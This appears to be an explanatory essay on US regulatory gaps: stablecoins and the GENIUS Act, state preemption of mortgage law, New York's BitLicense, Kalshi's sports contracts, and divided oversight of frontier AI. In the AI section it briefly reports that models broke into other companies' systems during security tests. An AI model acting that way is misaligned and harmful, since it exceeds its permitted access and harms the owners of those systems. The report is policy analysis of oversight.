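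Suppose a trading firm wires $1 million to Circle, the American company that issues USDC, the second-largest stablecoin. Circle creates 1 million coins, sends them to the firm and invests the dollars, mostly in short-term Treasury debt and repo. When the firm wants its money back, it returns the coins. Circle destroys them and wires back $1 million.

Most people buy USDC from other traders on an exchange and never deal with Circle. The price stays near a dollar because large customers can redeem coins with Circle for $1 each. If the price slips to 99 cents, a firm can buy 1 million coins for $990,000, redeem them for $1 million and keep $10,000. Its buying pushes the price back up. This works only while traders believe the reserve is intact and Circle can pay promptly.

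A payment app such as Venmo also holds dollars for its customers, but a Venmo balance exists only in Venmo's own records and has no market price that could fall. A stablecoin trades day and night, and strangers can transfer it to each other without the issuer's help. Holders often park cash in it between trades, as investors do with a money market fund, and its reserve resembles a money fund's portfolio. Circle keeps most of its reserve in a money market fund that BlackRock runs under SEC rules. Holders who doubt the reserve have the same reason to get out before others that the Reserve Primary Fund's investors had in 2008. Unlike a money fund, Circle does not pay the interest on its portfolio to the holders of its stablecoin.

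### TerraUSD had no adequate reserve

TerraUSD, which Terraform Labs launched in 2020, relied on a second token called Luna. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, or the reverse. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy it, swap it for a dollar of Luna and sell the Luna for a profit of two cents.

The scheme depended on somebody wanting to buy the Luna. At $80 per Luna, redeeming 1 million TerraUSD created 12,500 new Luna. At $1 it created 1 million, and at one cent, 100 million. Each wave of redemptions therefore increased the supply of Luna, lowered its price and made the next wave more damaging.

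By May 2022 there was about $18 billion of TerraUSD, and most of it was deposited in a lending program that paid nearly 20% a year. Large withdrawals began on May 7. A foundation linked to Terraform spent most of its reserve of roughly $3 billion, largely bitcoin, but failed to save the peg. Within a week, TerraUSD was worth less than 20 cents and Luna almost nothing. The two tokens had lost about $40 billion of market value.

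Terraform had hidden an earlier failure. When the peg slipped in May 2021, a trading firm quietly bought TerraUSD to restore it, while Terraform credited its algorithm with the recovery. In 2024, a jury found the company and its founder, Do Kwon, liable for fraud. Kwon later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and received a 15-year sentence.

The collapse is weak evidence about coins with real reserves. Tether also fell, to about 95 cents, but it redeemed roughly $10 billion of coins that month and recovered.

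### USDC and Silicon Valley Bank

USDC's trouble came from its bank deposits, the part of its reserve that looked most like cash. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023. That night Circle, which issues USDC, disclosed that $3.3 billion of the reserve, about 8%, was still at the bank. Deposit insurance covered only $250,000 of it.

On Saturday USDC fell to about 87 cents, which was lower than the reserve seemed to justify. With about $43 billion of coins outstanding, losing every dollar Circle held at the bank would have left roughly 92 cents behind each coin, and a total loss was unlikely because the bank still had substantial assets. But Circle could not wire dollars until banks reopened, and Coinbase had suspended its one-for-one exchange of USDC for dollars over the weekend, so anyone who wanted cash at once had to accept what other traders would pay. Some sellers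 probably also feared that more banks would fail or that a run would begin on Monday.

Circle promised on Saturday to cover any shortfall from its own resources. On Sunday evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could withdraw their full balances the next day. USDC returned to nearly a dollar on Monday, but holders redeemed about $10 billion of it over the following weeks.

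The government was trying to stop a run on banks, but its rescue also protected USDC holders because Circle was the failed bank's largest depositor. No federal law entitled those holders to protection. It is unclear whether Circle's own promise would have been enough without the rescue.

### Agencies that claimed stablecoins and agencies that waited

The CFTC acted first among the market regulators. In October 2021 it fined Tether's issuer $41 million for claiming that dollars fully backed its coins. The agency found that the company had held enough currency to back them on only 27.6% of the days in a 26-month sample. But the CFTC's authority over commodity fraud did not let it set reserve rules.

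In November 2021 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, joined by the FDIC and the OCC, warned that stablecoins were vulnerable to runs and that no agency had full authority over them. It asked Congress to let only insured banks issue them. If Congress did not act, it wanted the Financial Stability Oversight Council to consider using its own powers. The council repeated the warning in later years but designated no stablecoin firm or activity.

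The SEC and the CFTC then disagreed about Binance USD, a stablecoin issued by Paxos. In February 2023 SEC staff told Paxos that they planned to recommend charges over the coin, which they considered an unregistered security. In March the CFTC called it a commodity in its suit against Binance. A judge rejected the SEC's theory in a related case in 2024, and the SEC closed its inquiry into Paxos soon afterwards. In April 2025 SEC staff said that stablecoins fully backed by liquid reserves and redeemable for a dollar were generally not securities.

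### Prior approval for banks' crypto business

Bank supervisors could not license a nonbank issuer, but they could decide how far banks dealt with crypto. In 2020 and January 2021, the OCC issued letters saying that national banks could hold customers' crypto, take deposits that backed stablecoins and use stablecoins for payments. In November 2021, under new leadership, it told banks to get its written non-objection before starting these activities. The FDIC asked banks for advance notice in April 2022, and the Federal Reserve did the same in August.

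In January 2023 the three federal banking agencies said in a joint statement that issuing or holding tokens on open public networks was "highly likely to be inconsistent" with safe banking. They added that they were not prohibiting or discouraging banks from serving any class of customer.

The case for caution rested largely on Silvergate, a California bank that specialized in crypto firms. After FTX failed, Silvergate's deposits from those firms fell from $11.9 billion to $3.8 billion in one quarter. The bank had to sell bonds at a loss to cover the withdrawals, and it announced in March 2023 that it would close. Depositors got their money back. Crypto customers tended to withdraw their deposits at the same time when prices fell, so a bank that relied on them was fragile even if it owned no crypto.

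Crypto companies complained that supervisors had pressed banks to drop lawful businesses as customers, a campaign they called "Operation Choke Point 2.0". Letters that Coinbase obtained through a lawsuit show that the FDIC had asked banks to pause or not expand their crypto activities. The FDIC's inspector general found in 2023 that the agency often set no date for finishing its review. A bank could therefore wait indefinitely without receiving a refusal it could challenge in court, and the public had no chance to comment on the policy.

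These letters mostly concerned products that banks wanted to offer, such as bitcoin trading, so they are weaker evidence that examiners ordered banks to close customers' accounts. Banks also had their own reasons to avoid the industry, including the cost of money-laundering checks. In December 2025 the OCC, now under a Trump appointee, reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to crypto firms and other lawful industries between 2020 and 2023. The finding supports the complaint about lost accounts, but the OCC blamed the banks and didn't establish how much they were responding to their supervisors.

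The OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve withdrew the requirements for advance approval or notice in March and April 2025. The agencies could both impose and withdraw these requirements without new legislation.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

The act lets licensed nonbanks issue payment stablecoins, according to A&O Shearman, so Congress rejected the working group's advice to let only insured banks issue them. The act and its licence requirement take effect on January 18, 2027. Exchanges have until July 2028 to stop selling coins from unlicensed issuers, except foreign issuers that meet certain conditions.

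Treasury bills in the dollar-for-dollar reserve can have at most 93 days left to maturity, and issuers generally may not pledge or lend out the assets. Each month the issuer must publish a report on its reserves, have an accounting firm examine it, and have its chief executive certify it. Luna could not have served as a reserve under these rules. But an algorithmic coin might still escape the act if its issuer owes holders no fixed sum, and Congress only ordered the Treasury to study such coins.

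The act addresses what happened to USDC less fully. Reserves may still include bank deposits far above the insurance limit. Regulators must write standards on how much an issuer can keep at one bank, which should make an 8% loss less likely. But an issuer has no guaranteed access to Federal Reserve loans if holders rush to redeem their coins.

Congress divided the supervision of issuers along existing charter lines:

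| Issuer | Supervisor | First proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a national bank or federal thrift; nonbank with a federal licence | OCC | February 2026 |
| Subsidiary of a state bank in the Federal Reserve System | Federal Reserve | September 2026 |
| Subsidiary of another insured state bank | FDIC | December 2025 |
| Subsidiary of an insured credit union | NCUA | February 2026 |
| Issuer with a state licence and no more than $10 billion of coins | State regulator | Varies |

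A state-licensed issuer that passes $10 billion has 360 days to move under federal oversight, unless it stops issuing new coins or gets a waiver. When the act passed, Tether and USDC made up well over four-fifths of the market. The threshold lets most issuers choose a state regulator, but most of the money falls under federal regulators or the rules for foreign issuers such as Tether.

### Five sets of rules and one deadline

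Congress told the agencies to finish their rules by July 18, 2026, but none of the bank supervisors' main rules was final by then. The FDIC had proposed the first rules, on applications from banks, according to Payment Expert (2026). The Federal Reserve's plan came last. It would require full reserves as well as capital for credit and operational risks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Federal Reserve proposes new stablecoin rules* (2026). The comment period ran for 60 days after official publication, so banks under the Federal Reserve may well reach January without final rules.

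The OCC finished its stablecoin rule in October, but *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* notes that money-laundering controls and sanctions need a separate rule with the Treasury. Two Treasury offices have proposed treating stablecoin issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main law against money laundering, according to a related OCC notice. In June, five federal agencies proposed requiring issuers to verify their customers' identities, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Agencies Propose Identity Verification Rule for Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

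The FDIC and the OCC write separate stablecoin rules, and both banks and financial technology firms have asked the FDIC to remove the differences between its proposed standards and the OCC's, according to Law360's *FDIC Urged To Align Stablecoin Rules With Other Regulators*. PYMNTS's *Banks Ask the Fed to Let Them Share a Stablecoin Issuer* (2026) points out that if banks with different charters owned an issuer together, as some banks want to do, three federal regulators could oversee participants in one business. The Federal Reserve's option for a joint application depends on whether the issuer counts as a subsidiary of each bank.

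The OCC has a more awkward case in USD1, the coin of World Liberty Financial, a venture tied to President Trump's family. In August 2026 the OCC gave preliminary approval for a national trust bank that would issue the coin (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump-linked World Liberty crypto venture gets preliminary approval from currency comptroller*). For now BitGo Bank & Trust issues USD1 and manages its reserves. On December 2, EconoTimes' *OCC Plans Review of USD1 Issuer After Brief Depeg, Gould Says* reported that the OCC would review the issuer after the coin briefly lost its peg. The president appoints the head of the OCC and can influence the agency in other ways, so even a fair review may not convince his critics.

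### Interest by another route

The ban on interest covers only issuers, so an issuer can share its earnings with an exchange that pays its customers. Coinbase offered up to 3.5% on USDC in October 2026, compared with 0.38% on an average savings account, according to ABC News' *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards* (2026). Money market funds grew in the 1970s by getting around a similar limit on the interest banks could pay.

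The OCC first proposed to presume that such arrangements broke the ban unless the issuer could show otherwise, but its final rule dropped the presumption. ABC News reports that exchanges can pass on earnings from the coins, which seems to conflict with Roll Call's description of a bar on payments merely for holding them. Payments for supplying coins to a pool that other traders draw on would probably be allowed. Much will depend on how the OCC treats an exchange that pays customers on an ordinary balance but requires some minor activity in return.

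Banks say that stablecoin rewards could drain trillions of dollars of deposits and reduce lending. The effect on banks as a whole may be smaller. If a saver moves $1,000 into USDC and Circle buys a Treasury bill with it, the seller of the bill will usually put the $1,000 in a bank. But a small local bank may lose a stable savings account while a large bank gains a corporate deposit that can be withdrawn overnight. Consumer groups also worry that customers will mistake the rewards for interest on an insured account.

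### Why this gap closed first

Congress closed the stablecoin gap but not the exchange gap. Both had led to heavy losses in 2022, so the scale of harm cannot explain the difference. The stablecoin bill was easier to write because it gave a bank-like product to bank supervisors and went through the banking committees. A bill on exchanges had to change how authority was divided between the SEC and the CFTC, which answer to different committees.

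The stablecoin bill also gave something to most of the groups that could have blocked it. Banks got the ban on interest and the right to issue coins, nonbank issuers got a federal licence, and states kept supervision of the smaller issuers. The Treasury gained buyers for its debt, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested stablecoins could create $2 trillion of demand. The Senate passed the bill by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour, and the House by 308 to 122.

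World Liberty had already launched USD1 by then, and Democrats had objected to it, so the dispute over the president's crypto businesses cannot by itself explain why the CLARITY Act stalled in 2026. Timing may have mattered more. The vote came seven weeks before the midterm elections. The day before the vote, *New crypto bill looks at stablecoin yield, but passage still unlikely* (Williams, 2026) reported that Democrats had little incentive to support the bill, even after Republicans had revised it.

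Congress had also made the stablecoin law easier to pass by not saying whether exchanges could pay rewards on stablecoins, which left the question to the Senate's exchange bill. According to Roll Call, the bill's latest text would give regulators a year to define which rewards differ enough from deposit interest to be allowed. It would also let them later ban rewards they had allowed if community banks lost too many deposits.

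## State regulators beneath the federal agencies

The GENIUS Act left smaller stablecoin issuers to the states, which still do much of US financial regulation. About four-fifths of American banks have state charters, though most of these banks are small. States also license insurers (including AIG's insurance subsidiaries), nonbank lenders and money transmitters, and many cap interest rates on consumer loans. Federal law has removed much of their role in registering securities, but they can still pursue fraud. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, used a 1921 state law to investigate misleading stock research, and in 2003 ten investment firms agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle with him, the SEC and other regulators.

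States hold these powers only where federal law does not preempt, or override, state law. Congress often leaves the extent of preemption unclear, so a federal agency or a court can shrink the states' role without a new statute.

### State laws against predatory mortgages

Subprime lending grew quickly in the 1990s, and some lenders persuaded homeowners to refinance repeatedly so they could collect fees. In 1999 North Carolina passed the first broad state law against such practices. The law banned refinancing that gave the borrower no real benefit and required lenders to consider whether borrowers could repay high-cost loans. By 2007, 29 states and the District of Columbia had laws of this kind.

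Some states went too far at first. Georgia's 2002 law made investors who bought a mortgage liable for the original lender's abuses. Rating agencies could not estimate that liability and refused to rate securities containing many Georgia loans, so the legislature weakened the law within six months.

The OCC told national banks in 2003 that Georgia's law did not apply to them. In January 2004 it adopted a general rule against state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's lending. State attorneys general had warned against the plan in 2003. The OCC argued that a bank could not run a nationwide business under fifty sets of mortgage rules. In place of the state laws, it banned deceptive practices and loans made mainly on the value of the house, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. These standards were less detailed than the stricter state laws.

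Two Supreme Court rulings settled who could supervise and sue national banks. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Court held by five votes to three that Michigan could not license or examine a national bank's mortgage subsidiary, even though the subsidiary was an ordinary state corporation. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), it held by five to four that New York's attorney general could sue national banks to enforce valid state laws, in that case laws against racial discrimination in lending. But he could not demand their records on his own authority, because that amounted to supervision. The investigation had begun in 2005, and the states recovered the power to sue only after the housing market had collapsed.

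### What preemption did to lending

The 2004 rule made it possible to measure the effect of the state laws because it exempted national banks from them but not other lenders. The economists Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani compared counties where national banks had large and small shares of mortgage lending, in states with and without predatory lending laws. If the rule mattered, lending should have grown most where national banks had a large share and a state law had restrained them. They estimated that the rule raised annual lending by 11% from 2004 to 2006 in the counties with the most national bank lending, relative to those with the least. House prices also rose faster there, by about 3.3% a year, and both lending and prices later fell sharply.

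A separate 2012 study of individual loan records by Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia and colleagues found that national banks made riskier loans after preemption in states with strong laws, and that those loans were more likely to default. In further work with Sanket Korgaonkar, Di Maggio and Kermani found that competitors also loosened their terms where national banks were strong. State law still prohibited these competitors from copying some of the banks' terms, so they offered more loans with low introductory rates or payments that did not cover the interest.

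These comparisons are good evidence that preemption worsened the boom and bust in the affected counties, but they don't show that it caused the national crisis. By the OCC's count, national banks and their subsidiaries made only about 12% of nonprime mortgages from 2005 to 2007. Independent mortgage companies, most of which state regulators supervised, made about half of all subprime loans. In 2006, 49 states reached a $325 million settlement with one of the largest, Ameriquest, over deceptive lending, but by then it had been making such loans for years.

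In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act narrowed preemption. State consumer finance laws are now preempted only if they discriminate against national banks, "significantly interfere" with the banks' powers or conflict with another federal law. The OCC must examine such laws case by case and support its decisions with substantial evidence. The act also reversed *Watters* by subjecting the banks' subsidiaries to state law, and it let states adopt stricter rules than the CFPB's. The changes took effect in July 2011. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to set a clear threshold for "significantly", so banks and states still litigate over individual laws.

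### What a money transmitter licence covers

States began licensing money transmitters to protect people who hand cash to a firm such as Western Union and rely on it to deliver. An applicant usually has to pass background checks, have a minimum net worth and post a bond. The firm must also hold cash, bank deposits, Treasury securities and similar safe investments, generally equal to the money customers have paid in that it has not yet delivered. Federal law makes it a crime to operate without a required state licence.

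This works well for a payment that takes a few days. But a crypto exchange may hold a customer's coins for years, and may also trade for itself, lend to customers and list its own tokens. The usual licence does little to address those conflicts or price manipulation. States also disagreed about whether crypto was money. In states that did not treat it as money, a licence could protect the customer's dollars but not the coins.

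### New York's BitLicense

New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into crypto firms in August 2013. Six months later Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, collapsed after losing hundreds of thousands of coins. The department adopted its BitLicense rules in June 2015, about five years after the first bitcoin exchanges opened.

| Subject | Typical money transmitter licence | BitLicense |
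|---|---|---|
| Capital | A minimum net worth | An amount the department sets for each firm |
| Customers' coins | Often no specific rule in 2015 | The firm must hold the same type and amount it owes, and may not lend or pledge them |
| New products | Usually no approval | Written approval for any material change |
| Computer security | Few specific duties | A written programme, annual testing and a responsible executive |

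The application fee for New York's BitLicense was only $5,000, but lawyers and compliance staff cost far more, and small firms had the most to lose from the expense. Kraken and several other exchanges left the state in August 2015, so New Yorkers had fewer exchanges to choose from. Coinbase did not get its licence until January 2017.

New Yorkers also had less exposure to FTX, which had no BitLicense and did not serve them. The department's record with firms it did supervise is more mixed. Gemini, an exchange with a New York trust charter, ran a programme that lent customers' crypto to Genesis. When Genesis stopped repaying in November 2022, customers could not withdraw about $900 million of assets. In 2024 Gemini agreed to ensure that customers got their assets back and to pay a $37 million fine. The custody rules did not prevent the loss because customers had agreed to lend their coins.

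The New York State Department of Financial Services intervened at an earlier stage with Binance USD. Paxos, a New York trust company, issued this stablecoin under the brand of Binance, then the largest crypto exchange. In February 2023 the department ordered Paxos to stop issuing new coins because of unresolved problems in how it oversaw its relationship with Binance. About $16 billion of the coins were outstanding, and holders continued to redeem them for a dollar each. The department could act without joining the dispute between the SEC and the CFTC over the coin's legal category because its authority came from Paxos's charter.

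### Sports bets on a futures exchange

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay out depending on the result of a sports game, an election or the weather. On Kalshi, an online exchange, a customer might pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a certain team wins. Another customer pays 40 cents for the opposite result, and the winner collects the dollar. The customer could make nearly the same bet against the house at a licensed sportsbook, under state rules on age, taxes and problem gambling.

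The CFTC approved Kalshi as an exchange in 2020. An approved exchange can list a new contract by certifying that it is legal, without waiting for the agency's consent. A competitor began selling contracts on sports in December 2024, and Kalshi followed in January. Two months later New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop, citing the state's ban on betting on college sports.

Kalshi argues that its contracts are swaps, over which the CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction when they trade on an approved exchange. This is plausible because the 2010 definition of a swap covers a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". But Congress also let the CFTC prohibit event contracts that involve gaming, war, terrorism, assassination or crime if they are contrary to the public interest. The agency's Regulation 40.11, adopted in 2011, banned these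 contracts outright. The agency used its powers to block contracts at one exchange in 2012 and at Kalshi in 2023, according to a CFTC (2026) rule proposal. The Kalshi contracts concerned control of Congress, and a court overturned the agency's decision in 2024. The CFTC then took no action against sports contracts.

### Three appeals courts

In April 2026, the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi in *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty*. The majority reasoned that a game's result has economic consequences for sponsors, television networks, teams and their towns, so a contract on it is a swap. It defined the field reserved for federal regulation as trading on approved exchanges rather than gambling in general, and concluded that New Jersey's laws could not apply there. New Jersey objected that this reasoning would make even a bingo game a swap. The majority answered that Congress had let the CFTC and the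 SEC refine the definition to exclude far-fetched cases.

In August the Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026) reached the opposite result for Nevada. The court accepted that federal law displaces state regulation of swaps on an approved exchange, but held that Kalshi's sports contracts were simply sports bets. It also found that Kalshi had listed them unlawfully because Regulation 40.11 prohibited gaming contracts. One judge largely agreed but doubted that Congress had barred all gaming contracts, since it seemed to have left that choice to the CFTC. He did not need to settle the question because Regulation 40.11 banned them at the time. *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals sides with California Tribes against Kalshi* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that in September the same court reversed a ruling that had denied two California tribes an order against Kalshi.

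The Sixth Circuit's *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), decided on September 25, went further for Ohio and Tennessee. It held that Kalshi had not shown its contracts were swaps, and that state gambling laws would apply even if they were. All three rulings concerned temporary orders. The Third Circuit asked only whether Kalshi had a reasonable chance of winning, which need not be better than even.

The states and the CFTC acted before the courts agreed. In April 2026 the CFTC sued Arizona, Connecticut, Illinois, New York and Wisconsin to protect the exchanges (Feldman 2026, *Prediction Markets’ Next Big Bet Is in the Appeals Courts*). It sued Utah in late October, and a day later Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, counted three petitions before the Supreme Court in early November. Ohio led 38 other states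 and the District of Columbia in asking the Court to hear New Jersey's case (Tupikova 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Such wide support suggests that the states were defending more than a partisan view of gambling. They also had money at stake, because they collect taxes from licensed sportsbooks.

### The CFTC rewrites its rules

The CFTC's position had changed completely. In June 2024 it proposed to define gaming broadly and ban contracts on sports and elections. The CFTC (2026) withdrew that proposal in February, asked for comments on a new approach in March and published a new proposal in June.

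In October the CFTC dealt with a problem created by its theory that event contracts are swaps. Ordinary customers may buy swaps only on an approved exchange, so if a bet on a football game is a swap, every state-licensed sportsbook has been selling illegal swaps. One new rule took licensed sportsbooks out of the swap definition, and a second, still a proposal, would add event contracts to it, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the aim as putting these markets beyond the reach of states. Two almost identical bets would then have different regulators, depending on who sold them.

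On December 4, the CFTC approved a final rule amending Regulation 40.11 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026). On the Monday after the approval, Kalshi asked the Supreme Court to delay its review of a prediction markets case because of the new rules (Yang, *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*).

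The amendment weakens the part of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning that relied on the old ban, but it does not answer the court's main point, that a sports bet is not a swap. The October proposal addresses that point more directly, and it may carry more weight than most agency interpretations because Congress expressly let the CFTC help define swaps. It would still leave in place the Sixth Circuit's view that state gambling laws survive whether or not sports bets are swaps. This regulatory gap is unusual because each side claims its existing rules apply. If the CFTC prevails, its rules against manipulation will apply, but it has far less experience with problem gambling than the states do.

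### Early warnings and lenient states

States have often acted before federal agencies. New Jersey, Texas and Alabama took action in September 2021 against Celsius, a crypto lender that promised high interest. Celsius froze withdrawals nine months later and went bankrupt owing customers about $4.7 billion. The SEC did not sue it until July 2023. Texas was also investigating FTX US over its interest-paying accounts in October 2022, a month before the exchange failed. But a state's order mainly protects its own residents, and Celsius kept taking money elsewhere.

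Some state rules later became national ones. The Dodd-Frank Act required nearly all mortgage lenders to check borrowers' ability to repay, a check North Carolina already required for high-cost loans. In June 2022 New York told its stablecoin issuers to hold full reserves, redeem coins within two business days and have an accountant check the reserve monthly. The GENIUS Act and the rules under it contain much the same protections. In both cases Congress could see how firms had coped with the requirements before extending them nationwide.

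State-by-state licensing leads to duplication and uneven supervision. A payment firm needs a licence in nearly every state to operate nationwide, although states now examine some large firms together. Holding many licences does not guarantee close supervision. Prime Trust, which held dollars and crypto for other companies under a Nevada charter, lost access to some of its customers' crypto in 2021 and spent other customers' money to replace it. When Nevada's regulator stepped in two years later, Prime Trust owed customers about $85 million in ordinary currency and had about $3 million.

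A lenient state can also weaken other states' rules when federal law lets a firm follow its home state's rules while doing business elsewhere. In 1978 the Supreme Court allowed national banks to charge out-of-state customers the interest rate permitted in the bank's home state. South Dakota removed its interest rate cap in 1980, and Citibank moved its credit card business there. Delaware followed in 1981 and attracted other large card issuers. By then Congress had given state banks a similar right, and many states loosened their caps to keep lenders from leaving.

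## AI oversight divided between sector regulators and frontier-model bodies

The United States has no general AI regulator. Agencies that oversee medicine, vehicles, credit and financial markets apply their existing laws to AI in those fields. Since 2023, a second layer of oversight has developed for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of a testing centre, a presidential task force, a voluntary agreement and a few state laws. Several members of Congress want to add a federal regulator.

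### Agencies that regulate AI by its use

The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. By 2025 it had authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets vehicle standards and can order recalls, but carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a self-driving system can reach the road without federal approval. The agency has required crash reports on automated driving since 2021. States decide whether driverless cars may carry passengers.

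In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination and entitles rejected applicants to the main reasons for the decision. A lender must give those reasons even if it relied on a model it doesn't fully understand. The CFPB and the bank supervisors enforce the act. In financial markets, the SEC and the CFTC rely mostly on general rules against fraud and manipulation. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on brokers and advisers whose software steers customers towards whatever profits the firm, but withdrew it in 2025.

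Sector regulators' authority over AI depends on how it is used, much as the SEC's authority depends on whether an asset is a security. Specialist regulators have an advantage because judging a hospital's mistakes takes different expertise from judging a lender's. But none of them has clear grounds to examine a general-purpose model whose developer has declared no particular use for it.

### Bodies and bills for frontier models

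ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to a mass public in November 2022. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department kept a testing centre from the same period and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests models that developers agree to share. A draft federal bill in June 2026 would have written the centre into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

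In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a former SEC chairman (Combs, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, 2026). The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the group reports to the president and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

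The task force began work in October with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and told one member to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). On December 3, its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for the nonbinding accord, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by the end of December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

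The SEC's program for investment banks was also voluntary, but banks that left risked trouble with European regulators. AI companies that leave mainly risk displeasing the administration and prompting a stricter law, which may be enough to keep them in while both threats are credible.

The main binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York put its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that wrote the BitLicense. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out its law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

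Congress has moved away from overriding these laws. The June draft would have preempted state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act of July, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures but generally left regulation of AI's use to the states, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that a revised version in November made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

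*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main AI bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests of models that developers agree to share | Operating, without licensing power |
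| September accord | Internal controls, outside auditors and board reviews at six companies | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Federal coordination, a risk report and incident reporting | Operating, under the president |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports | Law; New York's takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Checks by independent verifiers, with no binding federal safety standards | Bill |
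| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, with tests by independent verifiers | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies, safety standards, and liability for models' unintended acts against others | Discussion draft |

The current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their legislation. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the 60 votes most bills need, and the president could still veto whatever passes.

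### One model from training to the hospital

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It needs no licence to begin, and no official has a right to inspect the training run. California's law does require it to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

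Tern then uses the model internally to write code and help design its successor. California requires a developer of this size to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report serious incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But if Tern honestly describes a danger and continues using the model, the law gives the state no express power to stop it, and no federal agency has such a power either. In this respect, the law resembles securities disclosure more than bank supervision.

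This gap already mattered in 2026, when several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. Representative Sara Jacobs cited such incidents when she and two colleagues presented the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their draft would require tests before a company uses a model internally.

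When Tern wants to release the model, CAISI can test it if Tern agrees. The government has also improvised restrictions. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable the model. The White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, and the administration lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Officials can therefore stop some releases, but Tern has no published standard to meet.

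A bank now buys access to the model to help decide loan applications. The bank's supervisor can ask how the bank tested it, and a 1962 law lets the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve examine services that outside companies perform for banks. They might use that law to examine Tern's work for the bank, though it was written for bookkeeping and similar tasks. The federal supervisor of credit unions has lacked a similar power since the end of 2001, when Congress let it expire.

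If twenty banks buy the same model from Tern and a flaw makes it underestimate some kind of risk, each supervisor oversees its own banks but none oversees Tern. According to Paech, the Financial Stability Board has named AI as a possible new channel for systemic risk, and regulators worry that institutions relying on the same models will act in the same way at the same time. They also worry that a handful of firms, often outside any financial regulator's authority, supply the hardware, cloud capacity and models on which everyone else depends.

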